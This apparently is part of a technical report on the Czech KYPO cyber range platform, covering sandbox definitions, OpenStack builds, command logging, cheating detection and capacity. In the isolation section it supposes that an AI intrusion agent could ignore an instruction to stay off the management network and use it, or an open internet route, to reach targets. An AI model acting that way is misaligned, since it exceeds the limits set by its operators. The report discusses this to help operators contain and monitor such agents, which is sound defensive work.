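NÚKIB's reports give only partial information about the years after that. NÚKIB counted seven domestic and three international exercises in 2022 and highlighted Health Czech, a discussion exercise for hospitals and other health organisations. The account of 2023 reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal covers a discussion exercise for telecommunications companies and a test of communication channels. It is unclear whether a Cyber Czech exercise took place in either year.

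In the exercises section of its report for 2025, NÚKIB lists the NATO exercises Locked Shields and Cyber Coalition and an exercise in remote assistance between allies, but not Cyber Czech. The agency reports that it concentrated that year on a national plan for cybersecurity exercises. Cyber Czech therefore probably did not take place in 2025, and its status in 2026 is uncertain. The Czech armed forces ran a separate exercise, Cyber Call, which DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported from Brno in March 2026.

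Masaryk University also found other customers for the format. Its *Resilient and Ready* (2023) describes an exercise on the KYPO Cyber Range Platform for ČEZ, the largest Czech electricity producer. The exercise's story was inspired by attacks that used the malware Industroyer2 and CaddyWiper. The university's price list, *KYPO Cybersecurity Services*, offers a basic one-day exercise without a live Red team and more expensive versions with one, for 10 to 24 participants. None of these accounts mentions a Cyber Czech edition run on the platform's successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform.

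## How a sandbox is described in text files, from 2018

The organisers of Cyber Czech had found that a wiki page about a training network goes out of date when somebody changes the network without updating the page. In KYPO's third generation, which the developers began in 2018, the platform builds every sandbox from its written description, so a mistake in the description causes a mistake in the network, where somebody is likely to notice it.

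### From disk images to text

Instructors often prepare a training machine by hand. They install the programs, add the vulnerabilities, save the disk as an image and give out copies. To change one password later, somebody has to start the machine, make the change, save several gigabytes again and distribute the new file. A colleague who has both images cannot easily find the difference between them.

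Vykopal and colleagues said they moved away from binary images because instructors struggle to modify them. They cite SEED Labs, a free collection of security exercises that can serve hundreds of students but comes as fixed images.

The same correction takes one line in a text file. KYPO CRP requires the files to be in a repository managed by Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a set of files and records who changed which lines. Each version, or commit, has an identifier calculated from its contents, so two people who quote the same identifier have the same text. An instructor can go back to last year's network, or copy another university's and change only the part that doesn't suit the class.

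The other motive for text definitions was to save labour. Vykopal (2022) writes in *Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* that setting up sandboxes by hand takes too long for big classes. Between 2019 and 2022, about 650 students in 38 sessions used the university's text-defined environments, and some of them wrote definitions themselves.

The first KYPO platform already read its list of machines and networks from a JSON file, so the bigger change was probably in how software was installed on the machines. The project calls the whole description of a sandbox a sandbox definition. In it, the file `topology.yml` describes the machines and networks, and the directory `provisioning` describes the software.

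### Two hosts, two routers, two networks

Vykopal and colleagues published a complete topology definition of about 60 lines, called "small-sandbox". It is written in YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show which items belong to which.

| Field | Value in the example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | small-sandbox | The name of the definition |
| `hosts` | server, home | The computers at the ends of the network |
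| `base_box`, `image` | debian-9-x86_64 | The base image from which a machine starts |
| `base_box`, `man_user` | debian | The account that the platform uses to configure the machine |
| `flavor` | tiny1x2 | The virtual hardware, which by its name is one processor and 2 GB of memory |
| `routers` | server-router, home-router | Machines that pass traffic between networks |
| `cidr` of a router | 100.100.100.0/29 and 200.100.100.0/29 | The addresses on the router's outer side |
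| `networks` | server-switch, 10.10.20.0/24; home-switch, 10.10.30.0/24 | The local networks and their addresses |
| `net_mappings` | server at 10.10.20.5, home at 10.10.30.5 | Which network each host joins, and its address there |
| `router_mappings` | 10.10.20.1 and 10.10.30.1 | The same for the routers |
| `groups` | user-accessible: home, home-router | A shared label for several machines |

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share. A /24 network leaves eight bits free, which gives 256 addresses. A /29 leaves three bits free, which gives eight addresses, more than enough for a link between two routers.

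The result is two small local networks with the same layout. In one, the computer "home" connects through home-switch to home-router. In the other, "server" connects through server-switch to server-router. But no line in the file joins the two routers.

Masaryk University's *Topology Instance* describes three machines that KYPO CRP adds to every sandbox. A management node configures all the others over a separate network and is the only machine with a connection to the outside. Trainees reach the sandbox through a user access node. A border router links to each router in the definition, so a packet from "home" to "server" passes through home-router, the border router and server-router. With these additions, the four machines in the file become seven in the cloud, and a class of thirty needs 210 virtual machines instead of 120.

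In this file, the group name "user-accessible" is a label that lets the provisioning definition address home and home-router together, and it does not control access. Each network has its own `accessible_by_user` setting, and the platform connects the user access node only to networks where that setting is true.

### Software for bare machines

A machine that has just started from its base image contains little more than an operating system. Vykopal and colleagues' example of a provisioning definition has two tasks for "server", one to install a web server and one to copy a web application's files onto it.

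Ansible, an open-source configuration program, carries out such tasks in order. It logs in to each machine from outside, so the machine needs no special software. Each task specifies a desired result, for example that the Apache web server is installed, rather than the steps to reach it. Ansible downloads and installs Apache only if it is missing, so running the same file twice is safe.

Masaryk University's *How to design your hands-on cybersecurity training in KYPO CRP* (2022) explains Ansible's terms. A module is a piece of Ansible that does one job, such as installing a package. A task calls a module with particular settings. A role groups related tasks, variables and files, and a play assigns roles to machines. The plays go into `playbook.yml`, the only file that the provisioning directory must contain. This file needs only one line if the sandbox requires no extra software. An optional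 file, `requirements.yml`, lists roles that Ansible should download, usually from the public collection Ansible Galaxy.

Ansible also needs a list of the machines, called an inventory. The platform generates it from the topology definition, with each machine's management address, login name and groups. According to Masaryk University's *Sandbox Provisioning*, the platform creates seven groups automatically, including all hosts, all routers, all machines that users can reach, and all hidden hosts. An author can therefore install a program on every host without typing any addresses, and the playbook still works after someone adds another host.

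This helps people who know Ansible. On JAIST's *capability assessment tool*, a rating scale for training platforms, a platform is at level 2 if instructors don't need binary images but must master a program like Ansible. Level 3 requires a library of ready-made building blocks, such as vulnerable services. KYPO CRP fits the description of level 2, and public roles partly meet the requirement for level 3.

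KYPO still needs binary images because each machine has to start from one. Its developers make them with Packer, an open-source program that starts from an operating system's installation disk, follows a configuration file and saves the finished disk. Packer can use one configuration to produce images for both OpenStack and VirtualBox, a program that runs virtual machines on an ordinary computer. The university publishes both the configurations and the finished images. Vykopal and colleagues admit that preparing such an image is laborious and takes skills that many instructors lack.

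### One trainee's score

A third file, the training definition, contains the trainee's tasks in JSON. Instructors write it in the web portal or upload it there. Its history is separate from the sandbox's unless somebody exports it and adds it to the Git repository.

The published example is the nmap task from *Secret Laboratory*. It is the first scored phase of the game and is worth 100 points, and the author estimated it would take five minutes. The two 10-point hints name the tool and give the port on which the vulnerable program listens. The 15-point hint gives the nmap option that reveals program versions.

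A trainee who knows nmap but has forgotten its options might open the hints about the port and the version, type a wrong version number, and then correct it. The hints reduce her score to 100 − 10 − 15 = 75. The wrong answer doesn't seem to lower her score, since in a log record that Vykopal and colleagues reproduce from another training, a level is still worth its full 100 points after a mistake. The phase allows 100 wrong answers, a limit few people would reach, though a program could reach it in seconds.

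The published files don't match. *Secret Laboratory* sends the trainee to 10.1.26.9, but the small-sandbox has no machine at that address. To combine them, an instructor would have to change the address in the task to 10.10.20.5 and add the vulnerable program to the provisioning definition. Keeping the files separate lets one company network serve several trainings, but someone has to keep them consistent.

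According to Masaryk University's *Linear Training Definition*, a training can now contain questionnaires and a level that explains how to reach the sandbox, in addition to scored levels and pages of information. Authors can list the commands they expect trainees to use and the attack techniques involved, which come from the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. The portal locks a definition when its author releases it, but the author can withdraw the release, edit the tasks and release it again. Two classes that did a training with the same title may therefore have had different tasks. Only archiving locks a definition permanently, so an exported file in Git is the better record.

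### Hidden machines and containers

A map that shows every machine spoils an exercise in which trainees have to find them. Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Topology Definition* (2020), a variant of the example that the university archived in December 2020, addresses this by marking "server" as hidden and one network as closed to users. The platform still builds and configures the hidden machine but leaves it off the trainee's map.

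A hidden host still responds to a scan, so the trainee can discover it as an intruder would. A closed network has no link to the user access node, so the trainee has to find a way in from a machine she already controls. Authors have also been able to hide whole networks since December 2023, according to Masaryk University's release notes.

The platform gained support for containers in December 2022, according to the same release notes. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the core of the operating system with its host, so it uses less memory than another virtual machine. The sandbox's author adds a file, `containers.yml`, that lists the containers and the hosts they run on. In the example in Masaryk University's *Docker Containers in Sandbox Definitions*, one Debian host runs two containers, and trainees log in to them through ports 2222 and 2223.

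Containers are more fragile than the other parts of a sandbox. They stop if a provisioning task restarts the host, and unless the author has added a final step to start them again, the trainee receives a sandbox with two machines missing. The Debian 9 image from the small-sandbox cannot run containers, and the documentation recommends Debian 11.

### The same sandbox on a laptop

In 2019 the university began developing a second tool, Cyber Sandbox Creator, which builds sandboxes on an ordinary computer. It uses the same formats as KYPO CRP for the topology, provisioning and training definitions.

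Masaryk University's *Cyber Sandbox Creator* describes three commands. The first, `create-sandbox`, turns a topology definition into files for Vagrant, a program that creates virtual machines from text. The second, `manage-sandbox build`, runs Vagrant, which downloads the base images and starts them in VirtualBox. Ansible then installs the software. The third command deletes everything.

The small-sandbox needs about 8 GB of memory for its four machines, if the name of its hardware setting is accurate, and many laptops can spare that much. The full platform needs far more memory, at 48 GB, according to *kypo-lite*, Masaryk University's guide to installing OpenStack and KYPO CRP together on one computer. The guide also warns of slow performance, because this setup runs virtual machines inside other virtual machines.

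Vykopal and colleagues could teach up to 200 students at once this way because each student supplies the hardware. The web portal can still set the tasks and check the answers. In Masaryk University's *Training Workflow* for local sandboxes, the trainee finds the Git repository's address and the build command in the portal, builds the sandbox at home and submits flags as usual.

The most obvious limit on portability is size. Vykopal and colleagues put the maximum at about five hosts per student, too few for the 110 machines of Cyber Czech. The base images also differ slightly, since each has to suit its own virtualisation software. An early list, Masaryk University's *Known issues updated*, mentions that network interface names could vary between images, which would break a script that relied on them. Students' own computers also vary, and a few students needed help installing VirtualBox.

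Version 3.0.0 of Cyber Sandbox Creator dates from January 2022, before the platform gained containers or hidden networks. Version 3.1.0 followed, but a definition that depends on either feature may not build properly on a laptop.

The last limit is that a student who builds the sandbox has the whole definition, including hidden hosts, passwords and the flaws the instructor planted. Vykopal and colleagues did not mind this in practice classes. For exams and competitions, they used only the cloud, where students cannot see the files.

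### Answers that differ between sandboxes

Students can also cheat without reading any files, by copying a flag from a friend. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy the university tried in spring 2021 on a homework assignment in an introductory security course with 207 students. All the students had the same eight tasks, but the answers to five differed from student to student.

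Each student built a sandbox locally and entered a personal identifier, such as an e-mail address. The generator hashed this identifier, converting it into a value that is always the same for the same input, and used that value as a seed for pseudo-random numbers. These numbers determined the port for a remote login service, a username, a password and a sentence to hide in a file. Ansible built these values into the machines, and the generator sent the correct answers to the marking server.

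The server also recorded each time a student submitted another student's answer. One student entered port 16278, which was wrong in his sandbox. Ninety seconds later, another student submitted 16278, which was correct in that student's sandbox. The first student said he had typed a random number, which is hard to believe because there were 63,500 possible ports.

The paper counts seven suspicious cases, which is generous because it explains one of them by saying that people type "asd" to test a form. Most of the others remained unproved, and one student admitted working with a roommate. A separate check was perhaps more revealing. The instructors picked four students at random to demonstrate their solutions, and one had obtained a correct flag by opening a file on the server, when the task was to capture it from network traffic.

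Varying the answers can also change the difficulty slightly. The password was a number between 1300 and 2000, excluding 1337, which was too easy to guess. A student who tried the numbers in order might need anywhere from 1 to 700 attempts. With only 700 possible passwords, about 27 pairs of students would have shared one by chance if all 195 who logged in to the server had built a sandbox. Every student had the same network and the same flaws, so these differences are small compared with those possible in SecGen, a British tool that can give each student different services and vulnerabilities.

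KYPO CRP later adopted the method. Masaryk University's *APG Variables* explains the file `variables.yml`, in which an author lists each value to generate, its type and its limits. For example, an author can require a port between 1500 and 65000 other than 2323, a common alternative for that login service. The training definition then contains the variable's name in place of a fixed answer, and the portal warns the instructor if the names in the training and sandbox definitions do not match.

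Repeating a run requires the same values. The underlying library, Masaryk University's *automated-problem-generation-lib*, accepts a seed for this purpose, but the documented format of `variables.yml` has no field for one. In the cloud, it is therefore safer to save the generated answers or use fixed ones.

### What the text does not fix

Two sandboxes built from the same commit have the same machine names, internal addresses and routes between networks, and Ansible runs the same list of tasks on each. They can still contain different software, because a task that installs a package such as Apache usually doesn't specify a version, and Ansible installs whatever version the download server offers that day. The software will nearly always match if the sandboxes are built on the same afternoon, but probably not if they are built in different years. This can ruin a security training exercise,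 since the newer version may no longer have the flaw that the trainee is supposed to exploit.

The container example has the same weakness. It gives the image as "debian" without a version, so Docker, the program that runs the containers, uses the version currently marked "latest". Roles from Ansible Galaxy can also change this way.

A base image's name also does not identify one exact file. "debian-9-x86_64" specifies an operating system and a processor type, but two universities may store different files under that name, and an administrator can replace the file without changing the definition. Similarly, the local cloud's administrator defines what "tiny1x2" means.

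Debian 9 has a more serious problem, because Debian's developers ended support for it in June 2022 and have since moved its packages from the regular download servers to an archive. If someone builds the published small-sandbox from an old image today, the web server task will probably fail because the image still points to the old location. That failure is at least visible, unlike a silent change of version, which can go unnoticed for months.

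Timing varies even between two sandboxes built side by side. Machines finish starting in a different order, and an early scan may report a slow-starting service as closed. Vykopal and colleagues warn that other users of a shared cloud can disrupt a class by running heavy calculations. The sandboxes also differ in their identifiers and in the encryption keys their machines generate at first boot, although few exercises depend on these.

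The platform at first translated a topology definition into a template for Heat, OpenStack's own tool for creating infrastructure. It later used Terraform, and since June 2024 it has used OpenTofu. The small-sandbox also has more than one form, so a researcher who reports only its name doesn't tell readers exactly what an experiment used. In the paper, both hosts run Debian, and each router has its own range of outer addresses. In the documentation's inventory, "home" runs Windows and both routers share one outer network. The inventory also lists only a management node where the older description has three additional machines, so the developers seem to have merged their functions.

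The CyberRangeCZ Platform is the next such change. If it is as compatible as Masaryk University states, an existing definition should build on it with few or no changes. But a compatible format doesn't guarantee the same routers or background services, so a trial build is the only way to be sure.

### Pinned versions, mirrors and stored images

Masaryk University's *Training Workflow* for the cloud explains that the platform downloads the sandbox definition from its Git repository when an instructor has it build sandboxes. The repository's contents may have changed since the last class, so its address alone is a poor reference, and the easiest precaution is to record the Git commit.

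An author can then pin versions by writing the exact version next to the name of each package, role and container image. In the installation instructions that Masaryk University published with Cyber Sandbox Creator 3.0.0, the command limits the library that reads topology definitions to the 0.5 series. Another copy of the university's instructions, also titled *Cyber Sandbox Creator*, gives the same command without a version number, so it installs the newest version available.

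Pinning works only as long as the pinned version is available. Debian's regular servers normally keep just the current version of each package, so a build pinned to last year's version will stop with an error. The operators can avoid this by copying all the packages they need to a private mirror server and having every build download from there. They can do the same with roles and container images. The sandbox then also needs no internet connection while Ansible configures it. Somebody has to maintain the mirror and avoid updating its packages, because the exercise needs the old, vulnerable versions.

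Storing images is the most thorough option. The operators build the sandbox once, check that the planted flaw works, save the disk of every machine and start all later sandboxes from those disks. The software cannot change because nothing is left to download. But this brings back the binary images that the text files replaced, which are hard to inspect or correct. An image made for OpenStack usually needs conversion before it will run in VirtualBox. If the operators save a disk after the platform has generated its varying answers, every copy will contain the same answers.

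Keeping both the image and the text is sensible because the text describes what should be on the disk and lets someone make a new one, while the image preserves what was actually there. A checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents, lets a later user confirm that neither has changed. The topology definition that Masaryk University archived in 2020 has a checksum. That file is only 1.1 kilobytes, so storing it costs almost nothing, but disk images run to gigabytes and their storage is an ongoing expense.

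None of these measures controls timing. Operators can reserve servers so that other users do not interfere, and have a script check that every service responds before a run begins. Some variation will remain, and operators can find out how much by building the same sandbox several times and running the same scripted attack against each copy, ideally before anyone uses the sandbox to compare two AI intrusion agents.

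## How OpenStack builds and runs the sandboxes, 2018 to 2025

KYPO CRP translates the sandbox definition into requests to OpenStack, which creates the virtual machines. OpenStack consists of separate services that each manage one kind of resource. *OpenStack Components*, from the Czech national computing infrastructure for research, e-INFRA CZ, lists Nova as the compute service, Neutron as the networking service and Keystone as the identity service.

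Nova picks a physical server with enough free capacity and starts a virtual machine on it. Neutron creates the virtual networks and gives each machine a port, the equivalent of a socket on a switch. Keystone checks who is making a request and issues a temporary pass that the other services accept. According to the Linux company SUSE, Keystone also lists the addresses where programs can reach the other services, and Glance stores the disk images.

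To start the machine "home" from the small-sandbox, KYPO CRP has to identify itself to Keystone and ask Neutron for the network home-switch and a port with the address 10.10.30.5. It then asks Nova for a machine of size tiny1x2 that starts from the Debian image and uses that port.

Neutron handles much of the networking that the developers had built themselves for the first platform. But by default it blocks traffic sent under another machine's address, so the platform has to relax this rule for every virtual machine that acts as a router.

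### Which service does what

A standard installation puts two permanent servers in the cloud, according to the KYPO CRP deployment guide. One runs the platform's services on Kubernetes, a program that starts containers and restarts them after a crash. The other is a proxy used only to reach sandboxes over SSH, the usual protocol for a remote command line. Both servers and all the sandboxes connect to the same base network.

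The table follows a sandbox through the services listed in KYPO CRP's *Platform Components*.

| Step | What happens | Service that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in | The user proves her identity, and the platform looks up her role | OIDC Provider, User and Group Service |
| Pool | The instructor chooses a sandbox definition and the number of sandboxes | Sandbox Service |
| Machines | Terraform requests networks and machines from OpenStack | Sandbox Service |
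| Networking | Ansible sets up the network and distributes the users' keys | Sandbox Service |
| Provisioning | Ansible installs the software in the provisioning definition | Sandbox Service |
| Varying answers | The platform generates answers during the build and keeps them for marking | Answers Storage |
| Assignment | A trainee enters an access token and receives a free sandbox | Training Service |
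| Adaptive tasks | The platform chooses a task to suit the trainee's record | Adaptive Training Service, Smart Assistant Service |
| Deletion | The platform removes the sandbox from the cloud | Sandbox Service |

### From request to deletion

Before a class, the instructor estimates the resources needed from the number of students and the size of one sandbox, and checks that the cloud has enough capacity. The instructor then gives the platform the address of the Git repository. Bokri (2025) also gave the revision in *A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints*, a study at Cylab, the cyber defence laboratory of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Specifying the revision lets an instructor tie a class to one version of the files.

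Each sandbox in the pool then goes through three stages. In the first, Terraform compares the list of networks and machines that should exist with those that do, and has OpenStack create whatever is missing. At the end of this stage, the machines run only their base images.

The second stage connects the machines into a network. In Masaryk University's example inventory for the small-sandbox, both routers send traffic for unknown destinations to 100.100.100.1. The management node has routes to the server's network through 100.100.100.2 and to the home network through 100.100.100.3. A packet from "home" to "server" therefore passes through home-router, the management node and server-router. In this stage the platform also copies the users' public SSH keys to the machines, which then admit anyone who can prove possession of a matching private key.

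In the third stage, Ansible runs the instructor's playbook. It connects through the proxy and the management node, using a second set of addresses on the management network. The server at 10.10.20.5, for example, is 192.168.128.2 there. Ansible logs in with a separate management key, which probably serves a whole pool, since its file is named `pool_mng_key`.

The portal shows the status of each stage separately, so an instructor can see where a build stopped. The KYPO CRP overview of sandboxes gives no procedure for handling a failed build, but the consequences are fairly predictable from the order of the stages. If the cloud runs out of disk space in the first stage, some machines may already exist and take up room. If the playbook fails in the third, as it probably would with the old Debian 9 example, the machines are all running and someone could log in, but the web server is missing.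 Deleting the sandbox and building another is the safe response, and the spare sandboxes in the pool give the instructor time to do it. The third stage succeeds if Ansible finishes without an error, even if the planted flaw doesn't work.

When the pool is ready, the instructor creates a training session with a start time, an end time and an access token. The token identifies the session rather than the person, so a whole class can share it. The Training Service assigns sandboxes to trainees as they enter the session.

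KYPO CRP's *Conceptual Architecture* lists three ways to access a machine. SPICE shows the machine's screen through the virtualisation software, so it should work even if the trainee has broken the network inside the sandbox. Apache Guacamole opens a remote desktop in the browser. SSH provides a command line and is the obvious choice for an AI intrusion agent, since a language model reads and writes text.

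After the class, the Sandbox Service deletes the sandboxes and frees their memory and disk space. This also deletes any files an intruder left on a machine, so anyone who wants to examine them has to copy them out first. Records already in the central storage remain there.

### What separates the sandboxes

Neutron gives every sandbox its own virtual networks, so a frame sent in one sandbox does not reach the others, even if they all use the same addresses. The management node is not fully isolated, because it also connects to the base network that the sandboxes share with the proxy and the platform's own server.

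An intruder who took over a management node could therefore try to contact the management nodes of other sandboxes or the server that runs the portal. The main obstacle is OpenStack's security groups, which are firewall rules that the cloud applies outside the virtual machine. Even someone with administrator access to the machine cannot change them from inside it. How well they separate the sandboxes depends on each installation's rules.

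The management node has also taken on more work over the years. In Bokri's 2025 sandbox, it is the only machine not in the topology definition, so it seems to have replaced the user access node and the border router. This saves memory, but trainees' connections and configuration now go through a single machine.

The separation is weaker inside a sandbox. Every machine is connected to the management network, including hidden hosts and hosts on networks closed to trainees. An intruder with administrator rights on one host can see the extra network interface and could scan the other machines through it. If the firewall rules allow that traffic, the intruder can bypass the routers and attack a host that the exercise's author had placed several steps away. The 2014 design avoided this problem for its monitoring network by not connecting the users' machines to it.

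An AI agent told to stay off the management network might ignore the instruction and use that network as a shortcut to its target. Its flag would look the same as one captured by the intended route, so operators who compare agents would need to block or record traffic between hosts on that network.

Whether hosts can reach the internet is harder to establish. Masaryk University states that the management node alone connects to the outside, but its descriptions of the network and of provisioning do not state whether that node forwards other machines' traffic to the internet. Three pieces of evidence suggest that it can:

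- The example inventory has forwarding switched on at the management node, and the routers send it everything they cannot deliver themselves.
- Provisioning definitions routinely install packages, which each host has to download from somewhere.
- A thesis, *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP* (2023), includes a diagram of the routing between a sandbox and the internet.

So hosts in an ordinary installation can probably reach the internet during provisioning, unless the operators provide a local mirror. The same documentation describes no step that closes the route afterwards, so it is safest to assume that it stays open. An open route is convenient for students but could be dangerous with an AI agent that looks for other machines to attack. An operator should therefore test the connection from inside a finished sandbox and, if it works, block it at the base network.

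### One command on its way to storage

*Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) explains how the record of a trainee's command, such as `nmap --help` typed on a machine called "attacker", leaves the sandbox.

Bash, the program that reads commands on most Linux machines, has a setting named PS0, which it evaluates after reading a command and before running it. The toolset puts a call to the `logger` program in PS0, which writes the command to the machine's system log. A background program then uses Syslog, a standard protocol for log messages, to forward the entry over the management network to the sandbox's log server. This server signs and encrypts the entry and sends it to the central storage, which saves it as JSON.

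The record for this example contains the time, the user name "root", the machine's name and address, the directory `/home`, the command with its arguments, and the number of the sandbox. It also shows whether the trainee typed the command in Bash or in Metasploit, a program with a large collection of ready-made attacks. If the connection fails, the machine keeps the entries in memory and sends them later.

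`logger` runs before the command, so the record cannot include the command's output or whether it succeeded. It also omits answers to prompts, key combinations such as Ctrl+C, mouse clicks and everything on Windows machines. KYPO CRP's *Logs* overstates the coverage when it describes the platform as logging all the commands that students execute in the sandbox's command line.

As on the first platform, a trainee with administrator rights can switch the logging off. Švábenský and colleagues argue that the instructor would notice the missing entries, and that changes made on the machine can't affect entries already copied to central storage. Relying on the instructor is reasonable for a class of twenty, but a batch of several hundred unattended runs would need a program to detect the gaps.

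Another difficulty is that commands from many AI agents would not normally appear in the log. Bash uses PS0 only in interactive sessions, where it shows a prompt and waits for typing, but these agents send each command as a separate SSH request or write a script and run it. The program that runs the agent usually keeps its own transcript, including the output, which would be the better record for most purposes.

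The portal keeps a second log, which records when a trainee starts a level, takes a hint, views the solution or submits an answer, and saves the text of wrong answers. Together with the commands, these records show what a trainee tried and what she believed she had found.

### What trainees typed

Švábenský and colleagues tested the toolset on 50 people in four sessions between December 2019 and July 2020. The trainees played one of eight student-written games based on the same flaws. They had to scan a network, break into a server with Metasploit, copy a private SSH key, crack the password that protected it and use the key to enter another machine.

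The sessions produced 4,439 commands. Trainees entered between five and 358 each, with a median of 68. Thirty of the 50 trainees started with nmap, the correct tool, but only half of them set the target correctly in that first command. Across all the sessions, trainees ran a scan without a target in 14 cases. In another 13, they used an option that switches off port scanning, although the task was to scan ports. These facts are useful to a teacher, who would otherwise have to watch each of the 50 trainees.

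The times are less reliable. The median time between a trainee's first and last commands was 77 minutes, but the longest was over 19 hours, even though sessions lasted about two hours, presumably because someone left the sandbox open and came back to it. Švábenský and colleagues also note that a rapid burst of commands may indicate a script, which they did not see in their data. Such bursts would be normal if AI agents were using the sandboxes.

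The same group later used pattern mining and clustering to analyse 8,834 commands from 113 trainees in 18 sessions (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2022, *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering*). Pattern mining finds commands that often occur together or in the same order, while clustering groups trainees who use similar commands. Pattern mining worked well for analysing timing and how often trainees used each tool. Clustering showed that many trainees got stuck on the same problems.

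Two of their trainees had to crack the password of a ZIP archive. One ran the cracking program 24 times with various wrong options in about five minutes, paused for four minutes and then entered a correct command. The other tried to start the program under a Windows-style name, installed it, and got the command right at the first real attempt. The researchers suspect that both had looked for help elsewhere. That is plausible but can't be confirmed from the log, which records only what happened inside the sandbox.

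*Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021) combines 2,382 commands from 20 participants in a KYPO summer school with 3,178 commands from 26 students on EDURange, an American teaching platform. In *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), the platform used the records during the class to choose a suitable task for each trainee. The 86 students entered 8,332 commands. The paper gives a mean of 131 per student, but this is the average of the two class means. The mean across all students is about 97.

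*Hands-on cybersecurity training behavior data for process mining* (Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská, 2023) describes what may be the most convenient dataset for other researchers. Process mining reconstructs the steps of an activity from a list of timed events. The dataset has 11,757 events from two exercises, one with 52 trainees and no time limit, the other with 42 trainees and two hours under supervision. It combines the portal's events and the commands in the same tables, so users don't have to match them up.

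These collections probably overlap, since the same group drew on sessions from the same years, so adding up their totals would count some trainees twice. Anyone who rebuilt one of the games could still use the data to compare an AI agent with the students, checking whether it makes the same mistakes and how many commands it needs. For a fair comparison, the agent would also need the portal's tasks and hints, which guided the students from one step to the next.

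### Hardware, and thirty sandboxes on one server

Masaryk University lists two sets of requirements for organisations that don't already have OpenStack. For a trial, a desktop or virtual machine with two processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk should be enough. Regular use requires a server with 16 cores, 128 GB of memory, 2 TB of disk and at least two network interfaces, plus a separate virtual machine with two cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk.

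Bokri's test at Cylab on 21 November 2025 roughly indicates how many people such hardware can serve. The server had 251 GB of memory, a 1.7 TB disk and an Intel Xeon Gold 6330 processor, which Linux counts as 56 processors. This one machine ran both OpenStack and KYPO CRP, and outside participants connected through a VPN.

The training was about Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a logging component that many Java programs use. Trainees scanned a web server, sent it a specially written request and gained command-line access. Each sandbox had four machines.

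| Machine | Memory | Virtual processors | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's machine | 512 MB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Vulnerable server | 1 GB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Router | 512 MB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Management node | 2 GB | 1 | 17 GB |
| One sandbox | 4 GB | 4 | 41 GB |
| Thirty sandboxes | 120 GB | 120 | 1,230 GB |

The last row differs from Bokri's own totals of 90 processors and 1,312 GB, which are arithmetic slips.

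All 30 sandboxes completed their three stages. The disk was then full, because the platform's own machines and the stored images took up the rest. Memory was not a problem. The sandboxes were allocated more than twice as many processors as the server had, which works as long as most of the machines are idle. Bokri concluded that more disks would have allowed more sandboxes.

The management node accounts for two-fifths of the disk space in each sandbox, although no trainee works on it. The share grows if the operators want to monitor the hosts. For monitoring, KYPO CRP's *Sandbox Monitoring* recommends giving each management node 80 GB of disk, two processors and 4 GB of memory. With that setting, one of Bokri's sandboxes would take 104 GB, and the whole disk could hold at most 16. The server that Masaryk University recommends has a larger disk and 128 GB of memory. Thirty of the original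 sandboxes would leave only 8 GB of that memory for OpenStack, so memory would probably run out before disk space.

Bokri reports that the platform stayed stable and that everyone reached the training without trouble, but he gives little evidence of heavy use. He created extra accounts to increase the load and does not say how many people took part. The VPN server had recorded only 149 KB of traffic that day, less than one person would normally need to load a modern web page. Either very few participants used the VPN or the counter missed most of their traffic. The test shows that one server can hold thirty small sandboxes at once, but it gives little information about how the server would perform with thirty people or AI agents scanning and attacking at the same time.

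He also gives no build times. For a weekly class, it hardly matters whether a pool takes twenty minutes or two hours, because the instructor can start it the evening before. For experiments that need a fresh sandbox for every run, build time may determine how many runs are feasible. Operators would have to measure it on their own hardware, preferably with the whole pool building at once, since thirty sandboxes downloading and installing software compete for the same disk.

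### A comparison by the developers

*Capability Assessment Methodology and Comparative Analysis of Cybersecurity Training Platforms* (Beuran, Vykopal and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest comparison of KYPO CRP with another platform. The other platform is CyTrONE, which the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) has developed since 2015. The paper assigns each platform a level on 58 criteria, based on the features available in December 2022. The platforms' developers wrote the comparison. They presumably knew their systems better than any outsider, but they also chose the criteria and assessed their own work.

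KYPO CRP led CyTrONE by about 7 percentage points overall. The two were close on sandbox definitions, where CyTrONE led by 6 points, and on training definitions, where KYPO CRP led by 4. KYPO CRP led by 35 points on support for the training itself, with features such as hints, cheating detection and progress charts. CyTrONE led by 18 points on managing the network environment.

Training support has 20 of the 58 criteria, more than any other category, which favours KYPO CRP in the overall result. If the four categories counted equally, its lead would shrink to about 4 points. For trials of AI agents, hints and progress charts matter little, and the environment category, where KYPO CRP did worse, matters most.

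CyTrONE's advantage there comes largely from CyPROM, a component that can change the network or launch attacks during a session, either at a set time or in response to a trainee's progress. KYPO CRP had no equivalent. Neither platform could generate background traffic by itself, and the organisers of Cyber Czech had had to play the office workers because of the same limitation.

CyTrONE builds its machines directly with KVM, the virtualisation built into Linux. An administrator only has to install a few packages, but the developers had to write their own tools for managing groups of machines. OpenStack, which KYPO uses, provides those tools but needs dedicated servers and more skilled administrators. Beuran and colleagues concede that the extra work of installing and maintaining such a cloud may not be negligible.

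Their criteria include the share of builds that fail over ten rounds, build time and resource use. The published results show these only as levels on a chart. The measured values would be more useful to anyone planning hundreds of runs.

### Is it too complicated?

*CTF as a Service*, the March 2026 paper from the Public University of Navarre in Spain, objects mainly to the resources needed to start full virtual machines for each copy of a task. It proposes containers instead, which start faster and need less memory. It accepts that KYPO CRP has a broader purpose, since the platform was made for whole company networks, while the paper's competitions consist of separate puzzles.

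Their system saves resources partly by running several copies of each puzzle instead of one for each participant. It uses a participant's internet address to send her back to the same copy each time. When there are more participants than copies, some share a copy, and one person's changes can affect another. That may be acceptable in a competition, but it would spoil an experiment in which every run has to start from the same state. The system is also not especially simple, as it combines Proxmox, Terraform, Ansible, Docker Swarm and HAProxy.

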